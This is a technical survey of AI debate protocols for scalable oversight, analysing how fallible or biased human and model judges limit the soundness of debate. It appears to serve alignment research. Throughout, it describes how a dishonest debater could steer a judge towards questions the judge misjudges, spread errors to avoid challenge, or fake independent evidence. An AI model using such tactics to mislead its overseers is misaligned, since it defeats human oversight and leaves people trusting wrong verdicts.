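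| Error rate p | Average displacement (places) | Largest displacement (places) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 1/12 | 0.89 | 15 |
| 1/8 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 5.1 | 71 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 318 |

At an error rate of 1/12, the average displacement was nearly the same for lists of 1,024 items, as it should be if the total grows in proportion to n.

Window Sort takes on the order of n² steps. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues reduced this to n log n, the same as sorting without errors, in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018). Their 2025 version inserts new items in batches that double the length of the list, and repairs the order locally after each batch. It works for error rates below 1/4 if every pair has the same rate, but only below 1/11 if some comparisons may be much more reliable than others. Whether equally fast sorting is possible for every error rate below 1/2 is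 still open.

The 2025 guarantee holds even if an adversary sees every wrong comparison in advance and chooses the order in which the items arrive. This is a fair model of a dishonest debater who knows the judge's mistakes but can only rearrange the material. A debater who can also choose the material can do much more damage.

A similar method could help judge-guided halving. The procedure could ask whether everything is right up to each of five different steps near step 786,432, instead of asking five times about that step. Unless the flaw lies among them, all five questions have the same correct answer. Geissmann and colleagues prove that, for any p below 1/2, about log n comparisons of this general kind can place a new item in a nearly sorted list to within a constant times log n places of its correct position. The search would then end near the flaw, and someone would have to check the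 remaining steps by other means.

But the proof works only if the errors at neighbouring steps are independent, and a person who overlooks the flaw once will probably overlook it in all five questions.

### Judges who fail only on close calls

Some questions are misjudged because they are close calls. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives each item a value and the judge a threshold δ. If two values differ by more than δ, the judge correctly picks the larger. Otherwise, an adversary may choose the answer, and it may be the same every time. The model limits how far wrong each answer can be, but not how many answers can be wrong.

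The oldest method is to compare every pair and rank the items by their number of wins. It never ranks an item above one that is better by more than 2δ. Suppose x is better than y by more than 2δ. Anything y beats is at most δ better than y, so it is more than δ worse than x, and x beats it too. Since x also beats y, x has more wins.

No deterministic method can guarantee an error of less than 2δ. Suppose three items have values 0, δ and 2δ. The judge may wrongly prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, and will correctly prefer the third to the first. Each item then has one win and one loss, so the comparisons don't distinguish them, and a method that must choose the best may choose the worst.

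Comparing every pair of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. Ajtai and colleagues achieve the same 2δ guarantee with 4n^(3/2) comparisons, or about 126,000. Finding only the best item takes half as many. To find it, their method compares about √n candidates with one another, compares the one with the most wins with every remaining candidate, and eliminates those that lose to it. It repeats this until about √n candidates are left, then runs a final round of comparisons among them. Accepting an error of 3δ reduces the number of comparisons for a full ranking to the order of n^(5/4).

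Bubble sort, an ordinary sorting method, can do far worse. It compares neighbours in a list and swaps those in the wrong order. If the list starts in reverse order, with neighbours δ apart, every pair is too close to judge reliably. The judge can wrongly accept the order of every pair, which leaves the worst item in first place, (n − 1)δ below the best. A dishonest debater could similarly replace a good argument with a slightly worse one many times over, if the judge only ever compares each version with the one before. The judge could catch this by comparing the last version with the first.

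The model comes from psychology. In the 1800s, Weber and Fechner studied the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. This difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. Someone who needs a 5% difference can't reliably tell 100 grams from 103, or 10 kilograms from 10.3. On a logarithmic scale, the proportional difference becomes a fixed threshold like δ. L. L. Thurstone later applied the idea to comparisons of abstract qualities, which is closer to what a debate judge does.

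It's plausible that people comparing two answers behave like this when the answers are about equally good. But the values in the model are values as the judge perceives them. A judge who is biased towards long answers may see a long, bad answer as clearly better than a short, good one, and the methods above will then recover a ranking with the bias in it.

### What to ask instead

When repeating a question is useless, a protocol can substitute a different question that bears on the same point. This helps only if the cause of the first mistake doesn't also affect the second answer. The kind of independence required depends on what the protocol changes.

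Rephrasing the question works if the wording caused the mistake. A judge who tends to say yes, or who stumbled over a double negative, may well get the reversed question right. The judge who thinks that 1 is prime will give the same wrong answer in any wording. There is some evidence that new wording does little for AI judges, which matters if a model stands in for the human in most debates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models, since superseded, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models came from seven developers and were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options changed this figure by at most 0.03, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. (Kohli tested each wording separately, so a vote across several wordings might do somewhat better.)

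Bringing in other judges works if fewer than half of them share the misconception. Choosing judges with different training or employers may not ensure this. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different developers. Agreement among such judges is also weak evidence. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

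A better option may be to use fewer, more reliable judges. *Sorting from Crowdsourced Comparisons using Expert Verifications* (2023) combines a crowd that fails on close calls with an expert who can verify comparisons. The expert makes it possible to recover the exact order, and the aim is to do so with as few consultations as possible. This approach requires an expert who doesn't share the crowd's errors and a way to know which comparisons the expert should check.

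Further evidence can greatly raise the odds that a claim is true. Suppose a check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9, just as a single answer did at p = 0.1. Aksu's "odds law" extends this to several checks, each of which multiplies the odds by its own factor. Starting from even odds, ten such passes would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. But the checks must be independent both among true claims and among false ones. If ten studies of caffeine and learning rely on the same survey data, so that they all pass or all fail together, ten passes give odds of only 9 to 1.

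*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project, includes the *independence of evidence* problem. An AI system can supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source, and people who count them separately will become overconfident. Human bias makes this worse, because judges' biases are "highly correlated across time and across different judges". Even ten independent sources don't help much if the judge misreads them all in the same way. Some soundness proofs, including the one for prover-estimator debate, assume that independent evidence exists. AISI asks for which topics this assumption holds and how to test it.

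One of its suggestions is to use scalable oversight itself to settle questions about independence. Debate seems reasonably well suited to showing that two sources are dependent. If two studies share a dataset, a critic can point to it, and "do these studies use the same data?" is a good leaf question. Independence is harder to establish because nobody can point to the absence of a common source, so a judge has to infer it from the critic's failure to find one. A shared human bias is even harder to detect because the judge has it too.

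The last option is to split the claim differently, so that the debate ends at another kind of leaf. If the judge thinks that 1 is prime, most ways of splitting a count of the primes up to 20 don't help, because dividing the numbers into ranges, or into odd and even, still leaves some leaf that includes 1. But a debater could argue that a prime has exactly two divisors and then ask how many divisors 1 has. The judge may answer both questions correctly, without relying on the false belief. This works only if the new split avoids the belief that caused the error in the first, and somebody has to know or guess which belief that was.

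If two routes lead to different verdicts, at least one answer was wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, but it can justify calling in an expert. A protocol might also avoid asking questions that people misjudge. One open problem listed by AISI is whether the estimator, the opponent in prover-estimator debate, could block queries that exploit systematic human bias. The estimator would have to predict which questions the judge would get wrong, and the rules would have to stop a dishonest estimator from blocking questions the judge would get right.

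## How much error the structure of an argument can absorb

A debate can reach the right verdict even if the judge gets some question wrong every time, as long as the argument doesn't depend on that question alone. If 66 of 99 studies favour a conclusion, the judge can wrongly reject several of them and the conclusion still holds. This protection requires no extra human answers and works against persistent errors as well as random ones. The amount of protection depends on the shape of the debate tree.

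### The fewest answers that reverse a verdict

Suppose every leaf question has a correct answer, and these answers determine every claim above them, up to the root. A *sensitive block* is a set of these answers that would change the verdict at the root if all of them were reversed. If the smallest sensitive block has c answers, the verdict survives up to c − 1 misjudged leaves, but c misjudged leaves can reverse it if they form a sensitive block.

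A recurrence gives c, working up from the leaves. Every leaf has c = 1. For a claim with sub-claims,

c(claim) = the smallest value of Σ c(i) over the sub-claims i in B,

where B ranges over all sets of sub-claims whose joint reversal would change the verdict on the claim.

An AND claim holds only if all its sub-claims hold, so reversing any one of them overturns a true AND. Its c is therefore the lowest c among its sub-claims. An argument with a million steps that must all be right has a c of 1, however reliable the judge is on average. An OR claim holds if at least one sub-claim holds, so overturning a true OR requires reversing every true sub-claim, and its c is the sum of their c values. For false claims, the rules for AND and OR are swapped.

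In a balanced binary tree that alternates between AND and OR, the AND levels don't increase c for a true claim, and each OR level at most doubles it. A tree with 20 levels, ten of each kind, has 2^20 leaves, and c is at most 2^10 = 1,024. In general, c is at most √n for n leaves, but it can be as low as 1 if every true OR has only one true sub-claim.

Majority votes can absorb more errors. Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of its 99 sub-claims are true, and 66 of them are. Overturning the claim takes 17 reversals, which leave 49 sub-claims in favour. If every true claim on three levels has the same margin, the smallest sensitive block has 17^3 = 4,913 of the 99^3 = 970,299 leaves. Each level multiplies the block's share of the leaves by 17/99, so the share falls from 17% with one level to 2.9% with two and 0.5% with three.

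If each answer in this tree is independently wrong with probability 10%, about 97,000 answers are wrong, and the verdict at the root is still almost certain to be right. An adversary who chooses which answers are wrong needs only a twentieth as many to overturn the verdict. It can put 17 under each of 17 sub-claims of each of 17 higher-level sub-claims, so that every wrong answer contributes to the result.

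The recurrence assumes that all the leaf questions are different, so it may overstate how many errors an argument can absorb when its evidence is not independent. If 17 of the 66 favourable studies use the same survey and the judge wrongly trusts it, that one error can overturn the claim.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Counting wrong answers gives every leaf equal weight, but most protocols put only a few questions to the human and can ask the important ones more often. *Fractional block sensitivity*, which Li and colleagues borrowed from query complexity theory, accounts for this. It has two equivalent definitions, each a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints).

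One definition gives a weight w_B ≥ 0 to every sensitive block B, and maximises the total weight subject to a limit on overlaps:

maximise Σ w_B, such that for every answer i, the blocks containing i have a total weight of at most 1.

If the blocks had no answers in common, each could have weight 1, and the total would be the number of separate ways to overturn the verdict. The other definition gives a weight t_i ≥ 0 to every answer:

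minimise Σ t_i, such that the answers in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

The two programs always have the same optimum. This makes an optimum easy to confirm, since any valid t gives an upper limit on it and any valid w gives a lower limit.

For the claim with 66 of 99 sub-claims in favour, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero is therefore valid, and the total, 66/17, is an upper limit on the fractional block sensitivity. For the lower limit, the 66 sub-claims can be arranged in a circle. This gives 66 sets of 17 consecutive sub-claims, and each sub-claim belongs to 17 of the sets. Giving each set a weight of 1/17 respects the limit on overlaps, and the total is again 66/17. The fractional block sensitivity is therefore 66/17, or about 3.9. The same method works for any margin.

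| Sub-claims in favour, out of 99 | Fewest reversals that overturn the claim | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

A true AND with q sub-claims has a fractional block sensitivity of q.

These programs also determine how much error mass a verdict can absorb. Li and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their results. Let R be the fractional block sensitivity, and suppose question i is asked with probability p_i. The error mass is the total probability of the questions the judge gets wrong. The verdict changes only if those questions form a sensitive block. With the best weighting, p_i = t_i/R, every sensitive block has a mass of at least 1/R, so any error mass below 1/R leaves the verdict unchanged.

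No other weighting does better. If we pick a sensitive block B at random, with probability proportional to its optimal weight w_B, each question is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/R. The block's average mass is therefore at most 1/R, so at least one block has mass no greater than 1/R. A judge who misjudges exactly the questions in that block reverses the verdict, so the tolerable error mass is below 1/R under any weighting. For the single claim with 66 of 99 in favour, the limit is 17/66, or about 26%.

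When the levels of a tree are alike, their sensitivities multiply. The following figures are for true claims.

| Debate tree | Fewest reversals | Fractional block sensitivity | Limit on error mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2^20 steps that must all hold | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |
| 20 alternating AND and OR levels, all leaves true | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| The same, with one true sub-claim under every true OR | 1 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
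| Three levels with 66 of 99 in favour | 4,913 | 58.5 | 1.7% |

The second and third rows have the same limit even though their smallest blocks differ by a factor of 1,024. In the third row, only 1,024 leaves support the verdict, and the best weighting puts all its mass on them, so one misjudged leaf has a mass of 1/1,024. The 0.1% limit therefore applies to the judge's error rate on the questions that matter most, and average accuracy on other questions is a poor guide to that rate. A judge who is wrong on only 0.1% of all leaves can still get the verdict wrong.

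### A debate that samples the weak points

The weights t also tell a critic where to look. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice defends an answer and Bob looks for a mistake. All parties agree beforehand on a limit ρ and on the rule that combines verdicts on sub-claims. At each of d levels:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and gives an answer to each. She loses at once if her answers don't lead to the verdict she is defending.
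2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers. If it exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
3. Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/Σt, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.

At the bottom, the human answers one leaf question, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, a single one of the 50 that doesn't is enough to make her argument fail, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rule against sensitive arguments, the protocol rejects this argument without checking any papers. If she says that 66 papers support her claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must not support it, so Bob would find one of them by checking a paper at random at least about 26% of the time.

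The general proof has the same form. Suppose Alice defends a wrong verdict on the current claim, and let B be the set of sub-claims that she answers wrongly. Correcting the answers in B would make the verdict correct, so B is a sensitive block at Alice's answers, and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend another wrong answer one level down. Over d levels, each run catches her with probability at least ρ^−d, so about ρ^d log n runs are enough to make the chance of missing her negligible for claims of length n.

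In the tree with three levels and 66 of 99 in favour, a run catches a false claim with probability at least 1.7%. Catching it with 99% probability takes 268 runs, with one human answer each. Reading every leaf would take 970,299 answers. If all sub-claims had to hold, ρ would be 99, and the protocol would save nothing.

Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. This avoids the obfuscated arguments problem, in which neither debater can find the flaw. On every question, honest play is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does.

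The theorem assumes that the human's answers are correct, however. Suppose Alice is honest and answers correctly, but each of Bob's draws has a 0.1% chance of landing on a leaf the human misjudges. She then has a 24% chance of losing at least one of the 268 runs, so rejecting a claim after a single loss is too strict when the judge is fallible.

Counting losses works better. If misjudged leaves have a mass of at most ε in every tree Alice might present, an honest Alice loses at most a fraction ε of runs. A dishonest Alice loses at least 1.7% minus ε, because the judge might wrongly side with her on some of her false leaves. Her loss rate is therefore sure to be higher than an honest Alice's if ε is below 0.85%, half the limit on error mass. With ε = 0.2%, 1,000 runs keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 1% in either direction, if seven or more losses count as a rejection. This also works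 for persistent errors, since each run draws a new leaf.

The protocol needs to change so that a trusted computer, rather than Bob, makes the weighted draw. A dishonest Bob could ignore the weights and go straight to a leaf that the human judge gets wrong. He gains nothing by this if the judge is perfect, but he could win every run if the judge is fallible. The computer can solve the linear program and make the draw because Alice's answers and the combining rule are public. The assumption about ε is harder to guarantee, because Alice builds the tree and may design it to exploit the judge's errors. One possible defence is a rule that lets a debater overrule some of the judge's answers.

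### Why fewer questions are not enough

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, which sees the entire tree and can consult the human oracle m times. If every claim in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the whole tree has one of at least ρ^d. By the averaging argument above, the checker then asks about some sensitive block at most m/ρ^d times on average.

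Now imagine a second human who answers differently on that block and nowhere else. The correct verdict changes, but the checker can't tell the two humans apart unless it asks about something in the block, which happens with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − δ for both humans, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2δ) ρ^d.

For the three-level tree with the same margin at every claim, that is at least 58 questions at δ = 1%, compared with the protocol's 268. For a fixed chance of failure, the gap doesn't grow with depth.

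Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer, but it doesn't contradict this result. Bob finds the flaw by predicting the human's answers throughout the tree, and the theorem counts those predictions as questions to the oracle.

The proof treats the human as a black box, as does all earlier theory of debate. Protocols that exploit the inner workings of a computation can be far more efficient, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that they would work with people, because one would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgement.

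### Stability in prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate imposes the same restriction on arguments by another route. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* at a claim if, for every ε and every way of randomly changing the correct answers to its sub-claims such that each changes with probability at most ε,

P(the verdict on the claim changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

Because the changes may be correlated in any way, the smallest possible ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity. An adversary can reverse the answers in block B with probability ε·w_B. Each answer then changes with probability at most ε, and the verdict changes with probability ε·Σ w_B. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities in its definition, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the error.

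Errors can be much more likely to overturn a claim when they are correlated. With 66 of 99 sub-claims in favour and a 10% error rate on each, independent errors overturn the claim less than once in 10,000 times, while errors that affect 17 favourable sub-claims together can overturn it 39% of the time. The K-Lipschitz condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for stochastic human answers covers only independent errors, because it assumes a separate draw for each answer. For a panel of judges who tend to make the same mistakes, ρ is the safer measure.

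In this protocol, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, and Alice earns a reward if she correctly says that one of his figures is too high or too low. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ in each round, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could spread his error over so many sub-claims that no single one is worth challenging. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 sub-claims to be true, and all of them are. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low, but his account makes the conclusion certainly false.

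An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument to win. A dishonest Alice can't gain from an unstable one, because Bob can answer it with low probabilities. The protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. Alice needs to find only one stable way to split each claim.

It has drawbacks that the protocol of Li and colleagues avoids. Its guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions, and Bob's strategy must be adapted to Alice's. The bound on Bob's computing effort also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. The protocol as analysed is therefore impractical for the majority of 99 used to illustrate stability.

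### One prover and no opponent

If an argument can tolerate enough wrong answers, it may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single prover who reports the result of a long computation that consults the human ℓ times. They call the computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the answers change, even if those changes alter which questions come later.

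In the least demanding version of their protocol, the prover runs the whole computation and writes down every question with the human's answer. The prover then sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which makes it infeasible to alter any entry afterwards. A standard cryptographic proof shows that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output, but not that the answers on it are the human's. To check that, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the human those questions.

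If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the chance that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^−2, or about 14%.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. With ε = 1%, the protocol needs 200 human answers, however long the computation is, and about 460 reduce the chance of missing a higher error rate to 1%. This guarantee is computational, meaning that it holds only against provers who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against provers with unlimited computing power. It needs a number of human answers proportional to d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of successive rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers.

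The entries are checked against the human, not against the truth, so the human's own mistakes have to fit within the same ε. Suppose the human is wrong about a fraction h of the questions on the list. If the prover also falsifies a fraction a, the list can differ from the truth in a fraction a + h of places. The output is safe only if

a + h ≤ ε.

The 2/ε checks limit a to ε, which leaves no room for h. To leave room for human error, the verifier has to enforce a ≤ ε − h, which takes 2/(ε − h) checks. For ε = 1%, that is 400 human answers at h = 0.5% and 2,000 at h = 0.9%. At h = 1%, no number of checks is enough. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgement is error-prone, but any robustness used to absorb human error is no longer available to absorb a.

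The prover may also be able to raise h. When later questions depend on earlier answers, it could use a few undetected lies to steer the computation towards questions that people misjudge.

Signatures are one way to leave all of ε for human error. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies an oracle that digitally signs every answer. The prover can't forge an answer without the signing key, so the verifier doesn't need to spot-check the list, and the protocol works without an opponent or a robust computation. However, a signature proves that the human gave an answer, not that the answer is right. The human also has to answer every question in the computation, which is the effort debate was meant to save. Signatures are more practical if a trusted computer runs a model of the human judge and signs the model's answers.

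Robustness is a stronger requirement than low fractional block sensitivity. If a computation is ε-robust, every sensitive block has more than εℓ answers, so giving each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ) is valid, and the fractional block sensitivity is at most 1/ε. The reverse doesn't hold, because uniform spot checks can't concentrate on the answers that matter. In the three-level tree, 1/ε is about 198, while the fractional block sensitivity is 58.5. Robustness must also hold for every input to the computation, so a majority vote is robust only if no input produces a close vote.

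### Steps on which everything depends

Real arguments rarely consist entirely of majority votes. AISI acknowledges that most computations in practice are unstable at one or more points. For instance, before weighing the evidence on a drug, someone has to decide what "effective" means. If that decision is wrong, 99 independent studies can't correct the conclusion.

Such steps affect the two measures very differently. Suppose every claim in the three-level tree also depends on a leaf question about whether its sub-claims are the right ones. The smallest number of wrong answers that can reverse the verdict falls from 4,913 to 1, but fractional block sensitivity rises only by about a third, from 58.5 to about 78.5. The critical question at the top adds 1 to the total, those one level down add about 4, and those at the lowest level add about 15. Dishonesty by Alice at a critical step is therefore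 easy to detect, because the weights often send the debate there, but a single human mistake at that step can reverse the verdict. A protocol can tolerate a few critical questions if they are known and the answers to them are unusually reliable.

Long chains of critical steps are a more serious problem. The claim that no function in a program leaks data is an AND over every function. If the program has 5,000 functions and Alice goes through them one by one, the claim's fractional block sensitivity is 5,000. The opposite claim, that some function leaks data, has a fractional block sensitivity of 1 when it is true, since Alice can point to the function. Many claims about safety are like the first one and have a high fractional block sensitivity.

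Li and colleagues defend these protocols by arguing that it is reasonable to reject an argument that needs many fuzzy judgements to all be right, because there is little reason to believe it even if nobody is lying. This defence is persuasive when the judgements are fuzzy and their errors could add up, but less so for the long arguments with simple steps that people do rely on, such as a careful audit of a program.

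Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and leave the fuzzier, better-supported claims to debate. This would remove many long chains from the human's part of the tree. Someone would still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim, and every claim above it in the tree would depend on that judgment.

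Chen and colleagues propose adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps much more with random errors than with shared misconceptions, as the panels of judges with common blind spots showed. AISI asks whether threshold theorems, like those for noisy formulas, could show how to turn an unstable argument in ordinary language into a stable one. Such a theorem would need some source of independent errors.

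AISI also suggests that accidental mistakes should do less harm than strategic ones, so a weaker form of stability might be enough to rule out deliberate deception. Nobody has yet formalised this. The existing theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that both debaters know which parts of an argument are unstable, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in natural language. It is also unknown how often real tasks have stable arguments, and Chen and colleagues list this among the experiments still to be done.

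### Why checkable encodings don't solve the problem

Computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to make a single flaw show up in many places in a debate, even when the original argument depends on every step. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes debates in which the verifier reads only a constant number of bits of the transcript. Alice can make every check pass if the claim is true, and Bob can make a constant fraction of the possible checks fail if it is false. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a debate.

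Drucker's construction has two stages. In the first, both debaters write their messages in an error-resilient code, the kind that lets two people converse over a line that corrupts part of what they send. Two different conversations then differ in many places. If the claim is false, Bob can force a transcript that differs in a constant fraction of its bits from every transcript the original verifier would accept.

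In the second stage, Alice adds a proof that the original verifier would accept the transcript, in a format that allows random spot checks (a *probabilistically checkable proof of proximity*). If the transcript is far from every acceptable one, a constant fraction of the checks fail, whatever proof she writes. If the original verifier's circuit has s gates, the full debate is about s bits long, up to logarithmic factors.

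A verifier of this kind could also tolerate some reading errors. If it misreads a small enough share of the bits, false claims still fail noticeably more checks than true ones, and repeating the checks reveals the difference. But in cross-examination, misreading one bit of Bob's pointer can send the verifier to the wrong gate.

None of this corrects a wrong human answer, and with a human oracle the method can't even catch Alice's lies with only a few checks. The proof of proximity encodes the verifier's circuit, so it needs the rule for every gate. If one gate is the question "would a person call this study's methods sound?", there is no rule to encode. Alice can write down the wrong answer at that gate, do the rest of the computation correctly, and encode the result perfectly. The encoding spreads her reported answer across the whole transcript, so every bit is consistent with every other.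 Only asking a person about that study reveals the lie, and if the argument depends on a million such questions, the verifier doesn't know which one to ask.

This obstacle is fundamental. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. If the output depends on many unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues found an exception for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so one random question is enough to expose a false list of answers. But that question is usually a point in an abstract number system that doesn't correspond to any question in ordinary language, so a person couldn't answer it.

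A model that imitates the human judge does have code that can be written as a circuit. Chiesa and colleagues point to existing methods for proving cryptographically that a neural network, including a large language model, produced a given output. Methods like these could show that a debater reported the model's answers faithfully, without consulting a person. They couldn't show that the model answers as a careful person would, and they wouldn't detect any systematic mistakes it makes.

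## A small unknown share of misjudged questions when debaters choose what is asked

All the guarantees so far depend on some limit to human error. Under *fully adversarial error*, an adversary may falsify the human's answer to every question in a protocol. No debate can then be both complete and sound for a claim that depends on human judgement.

To see why, consider the review of caffeine and learning in two possible worlds. In the first, the studies are sound and the review's conclusion is true. In the second, most of the studies are flawed and the conclusion is false. The human calls every study sound in both worlds. The debaters know which world they are in but cannot prove it. A dishonest Bob in the first world can therefore say exactly what an honest Bob would say in the second, and a dishonest Alice in the second can say exactly what an honest Alice would say in the first. The verifier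 then sees the same debate and the same human answers in both worlds, so it accepts the conclusion with the same probability. Completeness requires that probability to be above 1/2 in the first world, while soundness requires it to be below 1/2 in the second.

This argument applies to every claim except those a computer can settle without asking anyone. It applies even when errors are limited, because the human has to be wrong only about the studies on which the two worlds differ. If an assumption about the human allows every answer in a claim's sensitive block to be wrong, no protocol can be reliable on that claim.

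### The noisy oracle problem

An oracle can be useful even if most of its answers are wrong. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) studies a verifier with limited computing time that consults a truthful, all-powerful prover. An adversary between them can block or change messages. If the adversary can change all of them, the prover is no help. But if 1% of the answers get through intact, a verifier that asks a question 459 times has a 99% chance of receiving at least one right answer, though it can't tell which one is right.

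In the simplest version, the verifier asks two oracles, one of which may be a liar, which side wins a board game from a given position. If they disagree, the verifier has them play the game out against each other. The truthful oracle wins because it has picked the winning side and makes no mistakes. Three decades before Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI, Feige and colleagues compared this to a judge hearing two lawyers. They proved that the verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE (those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), even over a noisy line where it doesn't know who sent which answer. If the adversary sees the prover's messages before sending its own, the verifier can settle nothing beyond PSPACE.

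Such a protocol survives when 99% of answers are wrong, but all the wrong answers come from the powerful side. The verifier can tell without error who has won a finished game, which is the human's job in AI debate. The method also relies on repetition to eventually produce a right answer, which a person with a persistent misconception may never give.

### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a weaker assumption than a perfect judge in a post for UK AISI in May 2025. It has three premises:

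1. Some long procedure, such as expanding the whole debate tree and asking a human every leaf question, would give safe answers if the human made no mistakes or only random ones.
2. Real people make too many systematic mistakes for that procedure to be safe as it stands.
3. The human is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones.

The aim is a protocol that is safe whenever the third premise holds. One could try to achieve this by changing the rules of the debate, or by making the long procedure more robust to errors and running an ordinary debate about the new procedure. Errors in known places are a separate and easier problem, because if people are bad at multiplying large numbers, for example, a computer can do the multiplication.

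Irving wants an assumption that is sensible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in proofs. A bound on the error mass does very little in an ordinary debate, although it looks like a good candidate because people presumably get most ordinary questions right. The bound limits how often the human misjudges questions drawn at random from μ, but the debaters choose the leaf question. Suppose there are a billion possible questions, all equally likely under μ, and ε is 0.1%. The human may then misjudge a million of them, and a dishonest debater needs only one on which the argument can be made to depend.

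The protocol wouldn't be much safer if the errors were scattered at random. Suppose a debater can put the decisive question in many different ways, and the human misjudges each version with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that the human misjudges at least one version is 63% with 1,000 versions and 99% with 4,600. A debater who can predict the human's answers can check every version privately and then ask one that the human will misjudge.

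### Natural and induced distributions

Irving distinguishes two distributions that μ might stand for. The *natural distribution* consists of the questions people normally receive. The *induced distribution* consists of the questions that reach the human at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well. He calls them "super different", because trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up only a tiny part of the natural distribution.

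How much this matters depends on how heavily the debaters can concentrate on particular questions. If no question is more than L times as likely in a debate as under the natural distribution, the human's error rate in debates is at most Lε. With ε = 0.1% and L = 10, the bound is a tolerable 1%. In the example with a billion questions, if the debaters always end at one of the million misjudged ones, L is 1,000 and the bound rises to 100%.

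It therefore seems natural to measure ε on the induced distribution. UK AISI's safety case sketch does this by requiring reliable human input over the distribution of questions that people judge in the debates. A developer can observe this distribution by running the trained debaters and collecting the leaf questions, whereas the natural distribution is partly unknown. A low error rate on the induced distribution also directly limits the share of verdicts that human error can make wrong. If each debate ends at one leaf and the human is wrong on 0.1% of those leaves, human error makes at most 0.1% of verdicts wrong.

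But the induced distribution changes as the debaters learn, and the main advantage of the natural distribution is that it does not. Training rewards a debater for winning by steering towards a misjudged question, so that question becomes more common. (The next section describes evidence that trained models do find human mistakes.) An error rate measured halfway through training may be far below the rate at the end, and one measured on last month's topics may not hold for this month's.

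It is also unclear what counts as a question. In a comment on the same post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in the direction the manipulator chooses. If the debaters' earlier statements can sway the judge, the "question" has to include everything the judge has read. "Is this study sound?" after ten misleading paragraphs is then a different question from the same words read alone, and it probably has almost no weight in any natural distribution.

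### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's protocol gives the critic a limited power to correct the judge. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks certain questions, and two further rules apply:

- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.
- The marked questions must have a total probability of at most ε under μ.

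An honest Bob marks exactly the questions the human gets wrong and supplies the right answers. By assumption, their mass is at most ε, so he is within his limit. The debate then runs as if the human were perfect, and a false claim loses. A dishonest Bob can mark any other set of the same size and replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore needs an argument that survives whatever set he picks. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

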